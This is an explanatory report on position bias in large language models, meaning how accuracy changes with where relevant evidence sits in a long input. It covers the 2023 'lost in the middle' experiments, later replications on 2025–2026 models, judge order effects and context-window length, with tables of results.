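# Position Bias in Large Language Models: What It Means for Long-Context Evaluation and Use

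## What position bias is and how it is measured

Position bias in a large language model is a change in the model's answers caused by where information appears in the input, when its position should not matter. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to earlier research on search engines, where a result's place in the list could influence people regardless of its relevance. In language models, the best-known form is a loss of accuracy when the answer lies deep inside a long input, for which Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) coined the phrase "lost in the middle".

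Suppose a lawyer gives a model a ninety-page supply contract and asks how much notice the buyer must give to end it. The answer, six months, appears in only one clause, and it is the same whether that clause is on page 2, page 45 or page 90. If the model answers correctly when the clause is on page 2 but incorrectly when it is on page 45, with the rest of the contract unchanged, the model has a position bias.

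Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones. A ninety-page contract comes to perhaps 60,000 tokens. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (Veseli, Chibane and colleagues, 2025) tested models with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, so the contract would fit into some of them but not others. Even when the contract fits, a model may not use the evidence in it effectively, and *Mixing Matters* (Behera, Solanki and Anand, 2026) treats the length of the available context and the effective use of its evidence as different properties.

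The relevant passage is the part of the input that contains the answer, which here is the termination clause. Papers also call it the gold document or the needle. Every other passage is a distractor. A clause about packaging is an easy distractor, while a clause that gives the seller three months' notice is a hard one because it seems to answer the question.

The passages can come from more than one document. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program called a retriever searches a collection for passages that match the question, and the system adds them to the model's input for it to use in its answer. A company with thousands of contracts might use RAG to fetch twenty clauses for the lawyer's question. The right clause may be first or eleventh among them. If the retriever missed it, the failure is due to search rather than position.

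### The position curve

A relocation test moves the relevant passage through the input and keeps everything else the same. For example, Behera and colleagues gave each question one relevant passage and nine distractors, and wrote ten versions of the input, one for each place the relevant passage could occupy. The question, the distractors and the number of tokens stayed fixed. A(*p*) is the share of questions the model answers correctly when the relevant passage is at place *p*, and the position curve is the plot of A(*p*) against *p*.

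Here is an invented curve for 100 contracts, each tested with its termination clause in five places:

| Place of the clause | Page 2 | Page 23 | Page 45 | Page 68 | Page 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A(*p*) | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

Three numbers summarise it:

- Primacy = A(start) − A(middle) = 0.90 − 0.74 = 0.16
- Recency = A(end) − A(middle) = 0.84 − 0.74 = 0.10
- Best-worst gap = max A(*p*) − min A(*p*) = 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20

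The gap is larger than the primacy because the lowest point of this curve is on page 68, and primacy and recency use only the start, middle and end. The gap also doesn't show which positions score higher. A curve that climbs steadily from 0.64 through 0.74 to 0.84 also has a gap of 0.20, but it has no dip in the middle. Its primacy is −0.10 and its recency is +0.10. Veseli and colleagues therefore measure the dip itself by adding primacy and recency if both are positive, and recording zero otherwise. The contracts score 0.26 on this measure and the climbing curve scores 0.

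Chance also tends to inflate the gap, because the gap cannot fall below zero. If a model's true accuracy is 0.80 at every place and the test uses 100 contracts, each measured A(*p*) has a standard error of 0.04, and the highest and lowest of five independent measurements would differ by about 0.09 on average. A relocation test uses the same questions at every place, so its measurements tend to rise and fall together and the accidental gap is usually smaller. Even so, a small gap on a small test is weak evidence of position bias.

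A position curve needs two reference lines, a floor and a ceiling. The floor is accuracy with no relevant passage in the input. It is rarely zero, since a model may answer correctly from its training or by guessing a common notice period. The ceiling is accuracy with the relevant passage alone. In the main comparison by Behera and colleagues, one small model had a floor of 0.09 and a ceiling of 0.64, which leaves a range of 0.55 for measuring an effect of position. The model's primacy was 0.05.

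The two lines also help readers avoid misinterpreting flat curves. The smallest model of the same design that Behera and colleagues tested had a ceiling of 0.009. It could hardly answer the questions even when given only the right passage, so its near-zero primacy was not evidence of robustness. Two other models scored 1.0 on an easy synthetic task wherever the needle was placed, but those flat results don't show whether position would affect the models on harder tasks.

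### When order should not matter

The ideal behind these measurements is permutation invariance, which means that reordering the passages does not change the answer. Li and colleagues define it in terms of average accuracy. If A(π) is the model's accuracy over all test questions when the passages are in order π, then A(π) ≈ A(π′) should hold for any two orders π and π′ of the same set of passages.

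Average accuracy can stay the same across positions even when individual answers change. If moving the clause from page 2 to page 45 turns ten right answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones, the curve stays flat, although twenty of the hundred contracts now get a different result. A stricter criterion requires the same answer to each question wherever the clause appears. *Make Position Uninformative* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this criterion and proves that the most accurate possible model would satisfy it if the relevant passage is equally likely to be in any position and the distractors are in no particular order. The best model ignores position under these conditions because position carries no information.

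Ranked search results violate the second condition. A retriever puts the passages that best match the question first, so the hardest distractors are near the top. Ma and colleagues show that a model trained on such lists benefits from discounting passages near the top that look like answers, and so learns to prefer late ones. This preference suits the training data, but it becomes a bias when the relevant passage can appear anywhere, as in a relocation test.

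Some material has no meaningful order. *RoToR* (Yoon, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of sets, table rows and most lists of answer options. An option such as "none of the above" is an exception, because it makes sense only in last place. Independent passages from different documents also have no meaningful order.

A story can change meaning when its parts are reordered. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) shuffled the detective novel *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* in blocks of four sentences, which kept each block readable but broke the chains of cause and effect between blocks. A question about who knew what before the murder may have a different answer in the shuffled book, or none, so a model that changes its answer has not made an error. The difference between text that depends on its order and text that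 does not can be measured. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) compared how surprising a text is to a language model before and after its sentences are shuffled. Shuffling made explanations written as stories more surprising, but made little difference to explanations that a program had filled in from a template, which behaved like a list of features.

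Most clauses in a contract would mean the same on another page, but a clause that refers to "the preceding clause" would not, and an amendment at the end may override something on page 12. A fair test of position bias therefore has to move a clause whose meaning and effect don't depend on where it appears.

### Length, option letters and judges

A model may also lose accuracy because the input is long. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put the evidence directly before the question and filled the input before it with blank space. This kept the evidence in the same favourable position, with no distracting text. With 30,000 blank tokens, accuracy still fell by up to 17 percent for one small open model from 2024 and up to 20 percent for another. Larger commercial models of that period mostly lost less in tests that put the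 padding between the evidence and the question.

A smaller experiment, reported in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), found the opposite. Accuracy barely changed when the number of documents grew from 10 to 30 and the relevant passage stayed first, but it did change when the passage was moved within a set of 20 documents. The experiment covered one model, and the position test used 40 questions, so the result is too limited to establish which effect is larger in general. It does show that either effect can appear without the other.

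Everyday changes to a document often mix the effects of length and position. Adding sixty pages of annexes to the back of the contract makes the input longer and puts the termination clause further from the end. To separate the two effects, a test has to vary both length and position. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) crosses four input lengths, from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, with ten evidence positions, which gives a separate position curve at each length. The curves can differ in shape. In the six open models from 2024 and early 2025 that Veseli and colleagues tested, primacy faded once the input filled more than about half of the context window. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) adds task difficulty to the influences on the measured curve.

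Multiple-choice tests have their own order effect. The options are short and close to the question, so the model has no long text to search, but it may favour a particular letter. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 open models by asking each question several times and rotating the options so that each appeared once under each letter. With this rotation, a model that always picks A chooses a different option each time. The paper measures how often the chosen option changes and, separately, how unevenly the changing answers are spread across the letters, because a model can score high on one measure and low on the other.

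Li and colleagues use "position bias" for the effects of both document position and answer-option position, but their results are a good reason to treat the two separately. For Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 percentage points with 20 English documents. When they moved the correct option from letter to letter, the gap was 15.3 points, and it rose to 56.9 when the input also included five worked examples. Across most models, results were best with the relevant document at the start or end, while for answer options they were generally much better with the correct one first.

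Language models also serve as judges that compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A judge may favour the answer it sees first. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) showed twelve judges pairs of answers in both orders and scored each verdict +1 for the first answer, −1 for the second and 0 for a tie. An unbiased judge averages zero. The twelve averaged +0.14, and only 64.8 percent of verdicts stayed the same when the order was swapped. The bias towards the first answer was strongest in two small models and close to zero in several stronger ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Qwen3-32B also averaged almost exactly zero, yet only 68.1 percent of its verdicts stayed the same, so here too verdicts can change with the order even when the average shows no bias.

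A model judging two answers is given both and doesn't have to search for them, whereas a model answering a question about a ninety-page contract may have to find one clause and use it. A fix for position bias in judging may therefore not help with long documents. In the rest of this report, "position bias" refers only to the effect of where evidence appears in the input.

### Measurement and trust

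Position bias complicates measurement because a test score depends on where the test puts the answers. On the invented curve, the model scores 90 percent if all the clauses are on page 2 and 70 percent if they are all on page 68. A model that scores 80 percent on every page would do worse than it on the first test and better on the second. Position bias also makes it harder for the lawyer to trust the model, since someone who has not read the contract does not know which point of the curve applies. Ma and colleagues make the same argument about RAG. Retrieval does not guarantee that the relevant passage lands in a good position, so the user can count only on the accuracy at the worst one. For Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, they measured 62.8 percent accuracy with the relevant document first among twenty and 51.3 percent with it fifteenth. The average over all positions, 80 percent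 on the invented curve, is a fair forecast for someone with many questions whose answers are spread evenly through the documents, but it does not guarantee that accuracy for one contract. If termination clauses in the lawyer's files usually appear near the end, the 84 percent for page 90 is more relevant, but the lawyer would have to know that about the files first.

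## The 2023 experiments that moved one relevant passage

AI companies greatly enlarged their models' context windows in the first half of 2023. Anthropic expanded Claude's from 8,000 tokens to 100,000 in May, and OpenAI expanded GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 4,000 to 16,000 in June. Researchers knew little about how well models used the extra text. Maor Ivgi and colleagues had compared placing a relevant paragraph at the start of the input with placing it at a random position. In July 2023, Liu and colleagues at Stanford, Berkeley and the company Samaya AI released the first results of experiments that moved the relevant passage through a series of fixed positions. Their two tasks were answering questions from Wikipedia passages and looking up random identifiers in a long list.

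### Answering questions from Wikipedia passages

The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches whose answers human annotators had marked in Wikipedia. Liu and colleagues used the 2,655 questions with an answer in a paragraph rather than a list or table. The relevant passage was a piece of the annotated paragraph, at most 100 tokens long. A retriever then supplied 9, 19 or 29 distractors, the Wikipedia passages that best matched the question but contained no accepted answer. For the question "who got the first nobel prize in physics", one distractor came from an article on Asian Americans in science and technology and named other winners of the physics prize.

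Liu and colleagues ordered the distractors from most to least relevant. In the twenty-passage version, they placed the relevant passage 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th. They told the model to answer using only the search results and warned that some might be irrelevant. A response counted as correct if it contained any of the accepted answers. A model could satisfy that rule by copying out all the passages, so they cut each response off at its first line break.

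These are the results for four models with twenty passages, in percent, with the best-worst gap in percentage points:

| Model | Floor | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Ceiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 | 22.0 |
| LongChat-13B (16K) | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 | 16.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 | 4.5 |
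| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 | 4.2 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo has the curve that made the paper famous, a lopsided U with a primacy of 22.0 points and a recency of 9.4. Accuracy fell by 18.6 points between the first place and the fifth, and the experiment tested nothing in between, so the advantage of the start may have belonged to the first passage alone. Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct had shallow dips that were lowest at the fifth place. LongChat-13B did slightly worse with the passage last than with it tenth, so its curve has no recency. Claude-1.3 was 16 points behind GPT-3.5-Turbo at the first place but 3 points ahead at the tenth, so a benchmark could rank either model higher depending on where it placed the passage.

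Liu and colleagues also tested versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-1.3 with longer context windows, of 16,000 and 100,000 tokens respectively. With twenty passages, each scored within 0.3 points of its shorter-window counterpart wherever the relevant passage was placed. The larger window did not make either model better at using text that already fit in the shorter one.

The longer-window GPT-3.5-Turbo could also take thirty passages, which allows a comparison across lengths:

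| Place of the relevant passage | 10 passages | 20 passages | 30 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 76.9 | 75.7 | 73.4 |
| Lowest of the places tested | 61.0 | 54.1 | 50.5 |
| Last | 62.5 | 63.1 | 63.7 |

Tripling the number of passages lowered the score by 3.5 points when the relevant passage was at the start, by nothing when it was at the end, and by 10.5 points at the lowest-scoring position. For this model, then, a longer input mostly hurt performance when the relevant passage was somewhere in between. The added passages were distractors, so the comparison can't separate how much of the drop came from length and how much from having more passages to confuse with the right one. The July abstract included the headline claim that performance "substantially decreases as the input context grows longer", which the final abstract omits.

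### What it means to fall below the floor

GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 53.8 percent of the questions correctly when the relevant passage, which contained the answer, was in tenth place. This was slightly worse than the 56.1 percent it got right with no passages at all.

This is possible because the model could already answer many of the questions from its training. Adding twenty passages can help it answer some questions it used to miss, but can also make it miss some it used to get right. Suppose the passages let the model gain correct answers on 15 percent of all the questions. To end up 2.3 points below the floor, it must then have lost correct answers on 17.3 percent. The published figures give only the net result, so the actual gains and losses could both be larger or smaller than in this example.

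The result does not show that the relevant passage itself hurt performance. Compared with the floor, the twenty-passage test added that passage, nineteen distractors and an instruction to rely only on the search results. The floor inputs averaged just 15 tokens for GPT-3.5-Turbo, too short to include the instruction. A model that followed the instruction but missed the relevant passage would have had to withhold a correct answer it could have given without the passages. A test with the same instruction and twenty distractors would have been a better baseline for measuring the value of the relevant passage.

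Later experiments on other models make it plausible that the added text caused some of the loss in accuracy. In *NanoKnow* (2026), a small model called nanochat scored 3.2 points lower on Natural Questions when given a single distractor and no relevant passage than when given no text at all. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which six models, given a passage before the question, disregarded an answer they had learned in training more than 60 percent of the time, whether or not the passage was relevant. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) reports the largest losses. On questions that a model with seven billion parameters had answered correctly without help, accuracy fell by 51.2 points with ordinary search results and by 41.6 points even with perfect retrieval. Those two figures probably overstate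 the harm somewhat, since accuracy can only fall on questions selected because the model had already answered them correctly.

The margin of 2.3 points is small, since each accuracy has a standard error of about one point with 2,655 questions. The evidence is stronger with thirty passages, where the longer-window GPT-3.5-Turbo was below its floor of 56.0 percent at every tested position except the first and last, and 5.5 points below it at the worst position. With ten passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo stayed above its floor at every position, and the Claude, MPT and LongChat models stayed above theirs at all three lengths. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the highest floor, so it had the most correct answers to lose.

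### Looking up random identifiers

Liu and colleagues built a second task, with almost no language in it, to test whether models could find something in a long input without having to understand a question and a passage. The input was a list of 75, 140 or 300 key-value pairs, and the model had to return the value for a given key. Every key and value was a random 128-bit identifier, written as 32 letters and digits with hyphens. Each list length had 500 examples, and the lists averaged about 3,800, 7,000 and 14,900 tokens for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

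A model can't guess such a value or know it from training, so its accuracy without the matching pair would be effectively zero, and a wrong answer is easier to interpret than in the Wikipedia task. Both versions of Claude-1.3 were nearly perfect at every length. The other models struggled, mostly with 140 or 300 pairs, and GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct did worst when the matching pair was in the middle. With 300 pairs, the longer-window GPT-3.5-Turbo found the value only 45.6 percent of the time at its worst position.

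When given 140 pairs with the right one at the start, LongChat-13B tended to write code to retrieve the value instead of giving it. The scoring counted this as an error, although it does little to show whether the model could find the pair. Scores on a relocation test can therefore reflect changes in how a model responds as well as in what it finds.

### Checks on other explanations

A dip in the middle could have causes other than position itself, and Liu and colleagues tested five of them on the Wikipedia task.

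Models might have done worse with the relevant passage in the middle because the distractors were too confusing. One experiment tested this by replacing the retrieved distractors with random Wikipedia passages, which made the relevant passage easy to spot from the words it shared with the question. All the models became more accurate, but they still did worse when the passage was in the middle. Hard distractors therefore reduced accuracy overall but didn't fully explain why it varied with position.

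Another possible explanation for the U-shaped curve was the order of the distractors, because a model might have learned from its training data to give more weight to the top of a list of search results. Liu and colleagues shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random. The curve remained, but accuracy fell slightly when the relevant passage came first and rose slightly when it came in the middle or at the end, so expectations about ranking may have contributed a little.

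Some questions also had more than one reasonable answer. For example, one question asked which team the American football player Robert Griffin III played for. The accepted answer was that he was a free agent, but one Wikipedia passage gave his team as the Baltimore Ravens, because the annotations and the copy of Wikipedia dated from different times. The results were similar on a subset of questions that other researchers had marked as unambiguous.

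Instruction tuning was another possible cause. In this later stage of training, a model learns from examples of instructions and good responses. The instruction often comes first in those examples, which might teach the model to give extra weight to the start of its input. The researchers compared MPT-30B-Instruct with its base model, MPT-30B. Both had U-shaped curves, but the gap between best and worst results was nearly 10 points for the base model and around 4 for the tuned one, so tuning had reduced the bias in this pair.

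The last experiment tested whether architecture matters. A decoder-only model, the kind behind most chatbots, can draw only on earlier tokens as it processes each token. An encoder-decoder model first reads the whole input in both directions and then writes its answer. Flan-UL2, an encoder-decoder model, was trained on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. With ten passages, which fit within that length, its best-worst gap was 1.9 points, compared with 4.0 to 15.9 for the six main models. With twenty or thirty passages, which exceeded that length, its performance dipped when the relevant passage was in the middle. Flan-T5-XXL, another encoder-decoder model, also had a deeper dip on longer inputs. Liu and colleagues suggested that reading each passage in the light of later ones helps a model judge which passage matters. That remains a hypothesis, because Flan-UL2 differs from the other models in its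 training as well as its architecture.

These checks rule out a few simple accounts of the dip. They do not identify its cause, and the paper describes them as preliminary.

### Results that did not fit a universal U shape

Claude-1.3 is a possible exception because its scores on the lookup task were near-perfect, but that task may have been too easy for it, and it had a shallow dip on the Wikipedia task. Larger models did not necessarily have flat curves either. Liu and colleagues ran GPT-4 on only 500 questions because a full test would have cost more than $6,000. It was the most accurate model, but it still did best with the passage at the start or end.

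Size did seem to affect the shape in Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta. With twenty passages, the versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters had U-shaped curves, but the 7-billion version showed essentially only recency. Earlier researchers had found that language models favour recent text, and Liu and colleagues suspected that those studies had missed primacy because their models were smaller still, with under one billion parameters. The size threshold may not be sharp, because *lost in the middle replicates*, an informal rerun of the ten-passage test on a compressed Llama-2 7B, found a curve its author compared to a Nike swoosh, with the worst accuracy in the middle.

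The tuned 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 had a gap of 10 points, half that of its base model. For the 70-billion-parameter version, tuning made little difference. The effect of tuning on MPT-30B therefore did not hold for every model.

In the standard set-up, the question came after the passages, so a decoder-only model could not use it while processing them. Liu and colleagues also tested prompts with the question both before and after the passages. On the lookup task, this made all the models nearly perfect at every length, and the longer-window GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 45.6 percent with the relevant item in the worst position to a perfect score. On the Wikipedia task, accuracy rose slightly when the relevant passage came first and fell slightly when it came elsewhere, and the plot of accuracy against position was still U-shaped.

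A plausible explanation is that a model that already has the key can pick out the exact match as it reads the list, whereas recognising the answer among twenty passages on related subjects takes more than matching strings. Whatever the reason, a remedy that works perfectly for looking up random identifiers in a synthetic task may do almost nothing for questions about real text, such as a lawyer's questions about a ninety-page contract.

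### The criterion and the limits of the study

Liu and colleagues argued that anyone who claims a model uses long inputs robustly must first show that moving the relevant passage barely changes the model's accuracy. They gave a minimal gap between accuracy at the best and worst positions as an example of such evidence, but they set no threshold.

The criterion is necessary but not sufficient. Claude-1.3 comes close to meeting it, with a gap of only 4.2 points among twenty passages. Its accuracy ranged from 55.9 to 60.1 percent depending on where the relevant passage was placed, but was 76.1 percent when it was given that passage alone. Adding the distractors therefore lowered its accuracy by at least 16 points at every position, and the gap doesn't show most of that loss.

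The inputs in the Wikipedia task were also short by later standards. Thirty passages came to about 4,400 tokens on average for GPT-3.5-Turbo, while the ninety-page contract has perhaps 60,000. The questions had brief factual answers, and each input in the main experiment contained exactly one relevant passage, unlike the real search results that the paper examined separately. The lawyer therefore can't infer from these results how a model would handle a question that depends on three clauses and a definition.

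The commercial models, including the one with the 22-point gap, are no longer available as well. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 13 September 2024 as the shutdown date for the two versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo in the study, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 6 November 2024 for Claude-1.3. The experimental design has remained in use, helped by the code and data that Liu and colleagues released. In 2026, Li and colleagues applied it to newer models, with twenty passages and the same five positions, and found gaps in English of 2.1 to 6.8 points.

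## The same experiment on models of 2025 and 2026

The eight newer models in the October 2026 experiment by Li and colleagues ranged from Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, to DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion, and included OpenAI's GPT-5.2. None had a gap close to the 22 points of GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023. However, two of the 2023 models already had gaps below 5 points, and the newer test was easier.

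### Twenty passages in four languages

The questions came from MLQA, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in several languages. Li and colleagues drew 500 questions each in English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish. They put the paragraph that answers the question among 19 others, in the same five places as in 2023, and counted a response as correct if it matched the accepted answer. The models answered without a reasoning mode. These are the gaps in percentage points:

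| Model | English | Arabic | Chinese | Spanish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 6.7 | 8.5 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 5.5 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
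| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the bias shrinks as models grow. The table supports this mainly for the step from the smallest model to the next. Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4 have the same average gap, although DeepSeek-V4 has 200 times as many parameters. In Arabic, Qwen3-8B's gap is less than half of DeepSeek-V4's.

Gaps were often larger outside English. The average gap across the eight models was 3.1 points in English, 4.0 in Chinese and 4.6 in both Arabic and Spanish. DeepSeek-V4's gap was 2.7 points in English and 6.2 in Arabic, but GPT-5.2 had its smallest gap in Arabic. Some of these differences may come from the questions, because each language had its own random sample. Even so, a curve measured in English may not apply to a lawyer's Arabic contracts.

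With 500 questions at each place, chance alone could produce a gap of two or three points, so many of these differences are too small to interpret. The shape of the curves is better evidence than any single gap. Most of the models did best with the relevant passage at the start or end, and so many models are unlikely to share that pattern by chance. Position probably still has a small effect.

The test may also understate the effect. Li and colleagues report no floor or ceiling, so readers cannot tell how many questions the models could have answered from memory. Such answers flatten a position curve because they do not depend on finding the passage.

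The distractors were also mild, because Li and colleagues picked them at random from the same dataset, whereas the main experiment in 2023 used the passages that best matched the question. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter, at least in very small models. The task was to recall a number attached to a particular word. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96 percent of the time with 8,000 to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler around the evidence. Its accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 percent when statements in the same format as the evidence filled the same space. Most of the drop came from statements that gave the same word a different number.

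A random Wikipedia paragraph is closer to neutral filler than to a plausible wrong answer. A contract that gives the buyer six months' notice, the seller three and a subcontractor one is harder, because a model could confuse the three periods. Liu's experiment did not compare accuracy across positions, so it can't show how much larger the gaps would be with harder distractors. Until someone repeats Li and colleagues' test with such distractors, its finding of small gaps applies only to passages that are easy to tell apart.

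### Whether reasoning removes the bias

Li and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 with reasoning mode on, which made the models write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Both models' position curves became flatter, and the paper describes reasoning models as almost immune to position bias.

The evidence for that claim is thin for long inputs. Both models come from one company, and the paper plots their reasoning-mode curves without giving the gaps. Without reasoning, their gaps in English were only 2.1 and 2.7 points, which left little bias to remove. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the approach is expensive, because the model has to generate many more tokens for each answer.

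To find out what reasoning repaired, they compared DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without it. Each question earned one point for every place of the relevant passage at which the model answered correctly, for a maximum of five. They then examined the 65 questions that scored higher with reasoning:

- In 38.4 percent, the model without reasoning had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting information in the passages.
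- In 27.7 percent, it had often cited supporting passages but left out the most relevant one.
- In the remaining 33.9 percent, the answers gave no clue to why reasoning had helped.

These figures describe how reasoning improves accuracy, not how it reduces position bias. A question that the model got wrong at all five places without reasoning and right at all five with it would count among the 65, although position made no difference in either mode. The analysis also leaves out questions on which reasoning made the model worse. The share of conflicts is surprisingly high, since randomly chosen passages should seldom contradict each other. Comparing passages more carefully could well flatten a model's curve, but this analysis does not establish that it explains the curves here.

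*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found large position effects in the same two reasoning models by moving the question instead of a passage. The experiment placed a school maths problem either at the end or in the middle of an input with 8,000 to 64,000 tokens of other text. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode differed between the two positions by at most 4 points when the other text was ordinary prose, and not at all when it consisted of solved maths problems.

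Unanswered maths problems had a much larger effect. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 14 points lower with its problem in the middle of 8,000 tokens, and 22 points lower at the longest length. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also in reasoning mode, fell from 100 to 68 percent accuracy at 8,000 tokens, and by 16 and 18 points at the two longer lengths. Each accuracy was measured on only 50 problems, so the 14-point drop could be due to chance, but the drop from 100 to 68 percent is very unlikely to be due to chance.

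When a problem is surrounded by other unanswered problems, a model may solve the wrong one. Across the first five models that Zhang and colleagues tested, 76 percent of wrong answers matched the answer to another problem in the input when the target problem was in the middle, compared with 22 percent when it was at the end. They acknowledge that interference from similar questions may describe the effect better than position does. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the flat curves for passages, but it shows that reasoning models can still be sensitive to position when an input contains text that closely resembles the relevant part.

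### Length as a share of the context window

The inputs that Li and colleagues used probably came to a few thousand tokens, which is only a few percent of a 128,000-token window. Veseli and colleagues had found in 2025 that this percentage affects the shape of the position curve. They measured relative length, which is the length of the input divided by the size of the model's context window:

L_rel = L_input / L_max

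The ninety-page contract, at 60,000 tokens, has a relative length of 0.47 in a 128,000-token window and 0.94 in a 64,000-token one.

The main experiment tested six open models with 24 to 70 billion parameters at seven relative lengths from 0.06 to 1. The relevant text was placed at the start, middle or end, and irrelevant text filled the rest. The experiment used four sets of 100 short puzzles with invented facts, so the models could not answer from memory. Each puzzle had a retrieval question and a reasoning question. For example, a puzzle might include the facts that Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie. The retrieval question might then be whether Julie is younger than Julian, which is one of the given facts. The reasoning question would be whether Samantha is younger than Julian, which requires both facts.

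Averaged over models and puzzles, the dip in the middle was deepest when the input filled about 25% of the context window for reasoning questions and 38% for retrieval questions. Primacy was fairly stable until the input filled half the window, then fell steeply. On retrieval questions it turned negative, meaning that accuracy was lower with the relevant text at the start than in the middle. Recency grew until the input filled half the window, then levelled off. In a nearly full window, accuracy depended mostly on how close the relevant text was to the end. When its window was full, Llama-3-70B did best on reasoning questions with the relevant text at the end, worse with it in the middle and worst with it at the start.

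The U shape therefore disappeared mainly because the models got worse at using the start of the input. Page 2 could be one of the safest places for the lawyer's termination clause if the model has a large window, but the riskiest if the contract almost fills the window.

This pattern could explain why some earlier studies did not replicate the dip. Studies that found a dip mostly used inputs of up to about 6,000 tokens, while ∞Bench used about 100,000 and did not find one. Inputs that long fill most of a 128,000-token window, and Veseli and colleagues found that primacy had faded when the window was that full. The explanation is plausible, but the earlier studies also differed in their models and tasks, and Veseli and colleagues did not rerun them at other lengths.

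One of the 2023 results fits the explanation poorly. Twenty Wikipedia passages came to roughly 2,900 tokens, which filled about 70 percent of the standard GPT-3.5-Turbo's window but less than 20 percent of the longer version's. The two versions had almost identical curves, whereas primacy should have been weaker in the standard version if relative length determined the curve. OpenAI may have offered essentially the same model with two different limits, in which case the advertised window would be the wrong basis for calculating relative length.

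Veseli and colleagues also used their paired questions to test whether position affects retrieving information or reasoning about it. Qwen-2.5-32B answered 82 percent of the reasoning questions correctly when it got the matching retrieval question right, and 38 percent when it did not. When retrieval succeeded, reasoning accuracy varied much less with position, and for some models hardly at all. This suggests that most of the bias arises during retrieval. However, the evidence is correlational, and the puzzles on which retrieval succeeded may also have been easier to reason about, although all the puzzles in a set had the same logical structure.

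Two further checks support the main pattern. It also appeared with real Wikipedia pages, on 100 questions that the models could answer only when they had the right page, and it was similar in the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1.

### Different curves in different models

Twenty passages may be too few to reveal a model's bias. Zehle and Aßenmacher (2026), in *Can Calibration of Positional Encodings Enhance Long Context Utilization?*, repeated the 2023 experiment with 20, 50 and 100 passages, or about 3,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. They tested two fairly small open models from 2024, using 500 questions in each of three runs, and had a larger model judge the answers. These are the accuracies in percent, with the gap in percentage points:

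| Model | Passages | Start | 20% in | Middle | 80% in | End | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 45.5 | 48.2 | 46.3 | 49.1 | 49.9 | 4.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | 36.5 | 40.5 | 40.1 | 38.9 | 48.2 | 11.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 27.5 | 31.5 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 44.5 | 17.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 20 | 57.9 | 52.7 | 56.0 | 55.4 | 56.2 | 5.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 50 | 57.7 | 51.6 | 54.1 | 51.9 | 55.3 | 6.1 |
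| Qwen-2.5-14B | 100 | 56.9 | 50.9 | 53.1 | 51.9 | 56.6 | 5.9 |

Llama-3.1-8B looks slightly less biased than Qwen-2.5-14B with twenty passages, but its gap is nearly three times as large with a hundred. Li and colleagues tested only twenty passages, so their results can't rule out a similar change in newer models.

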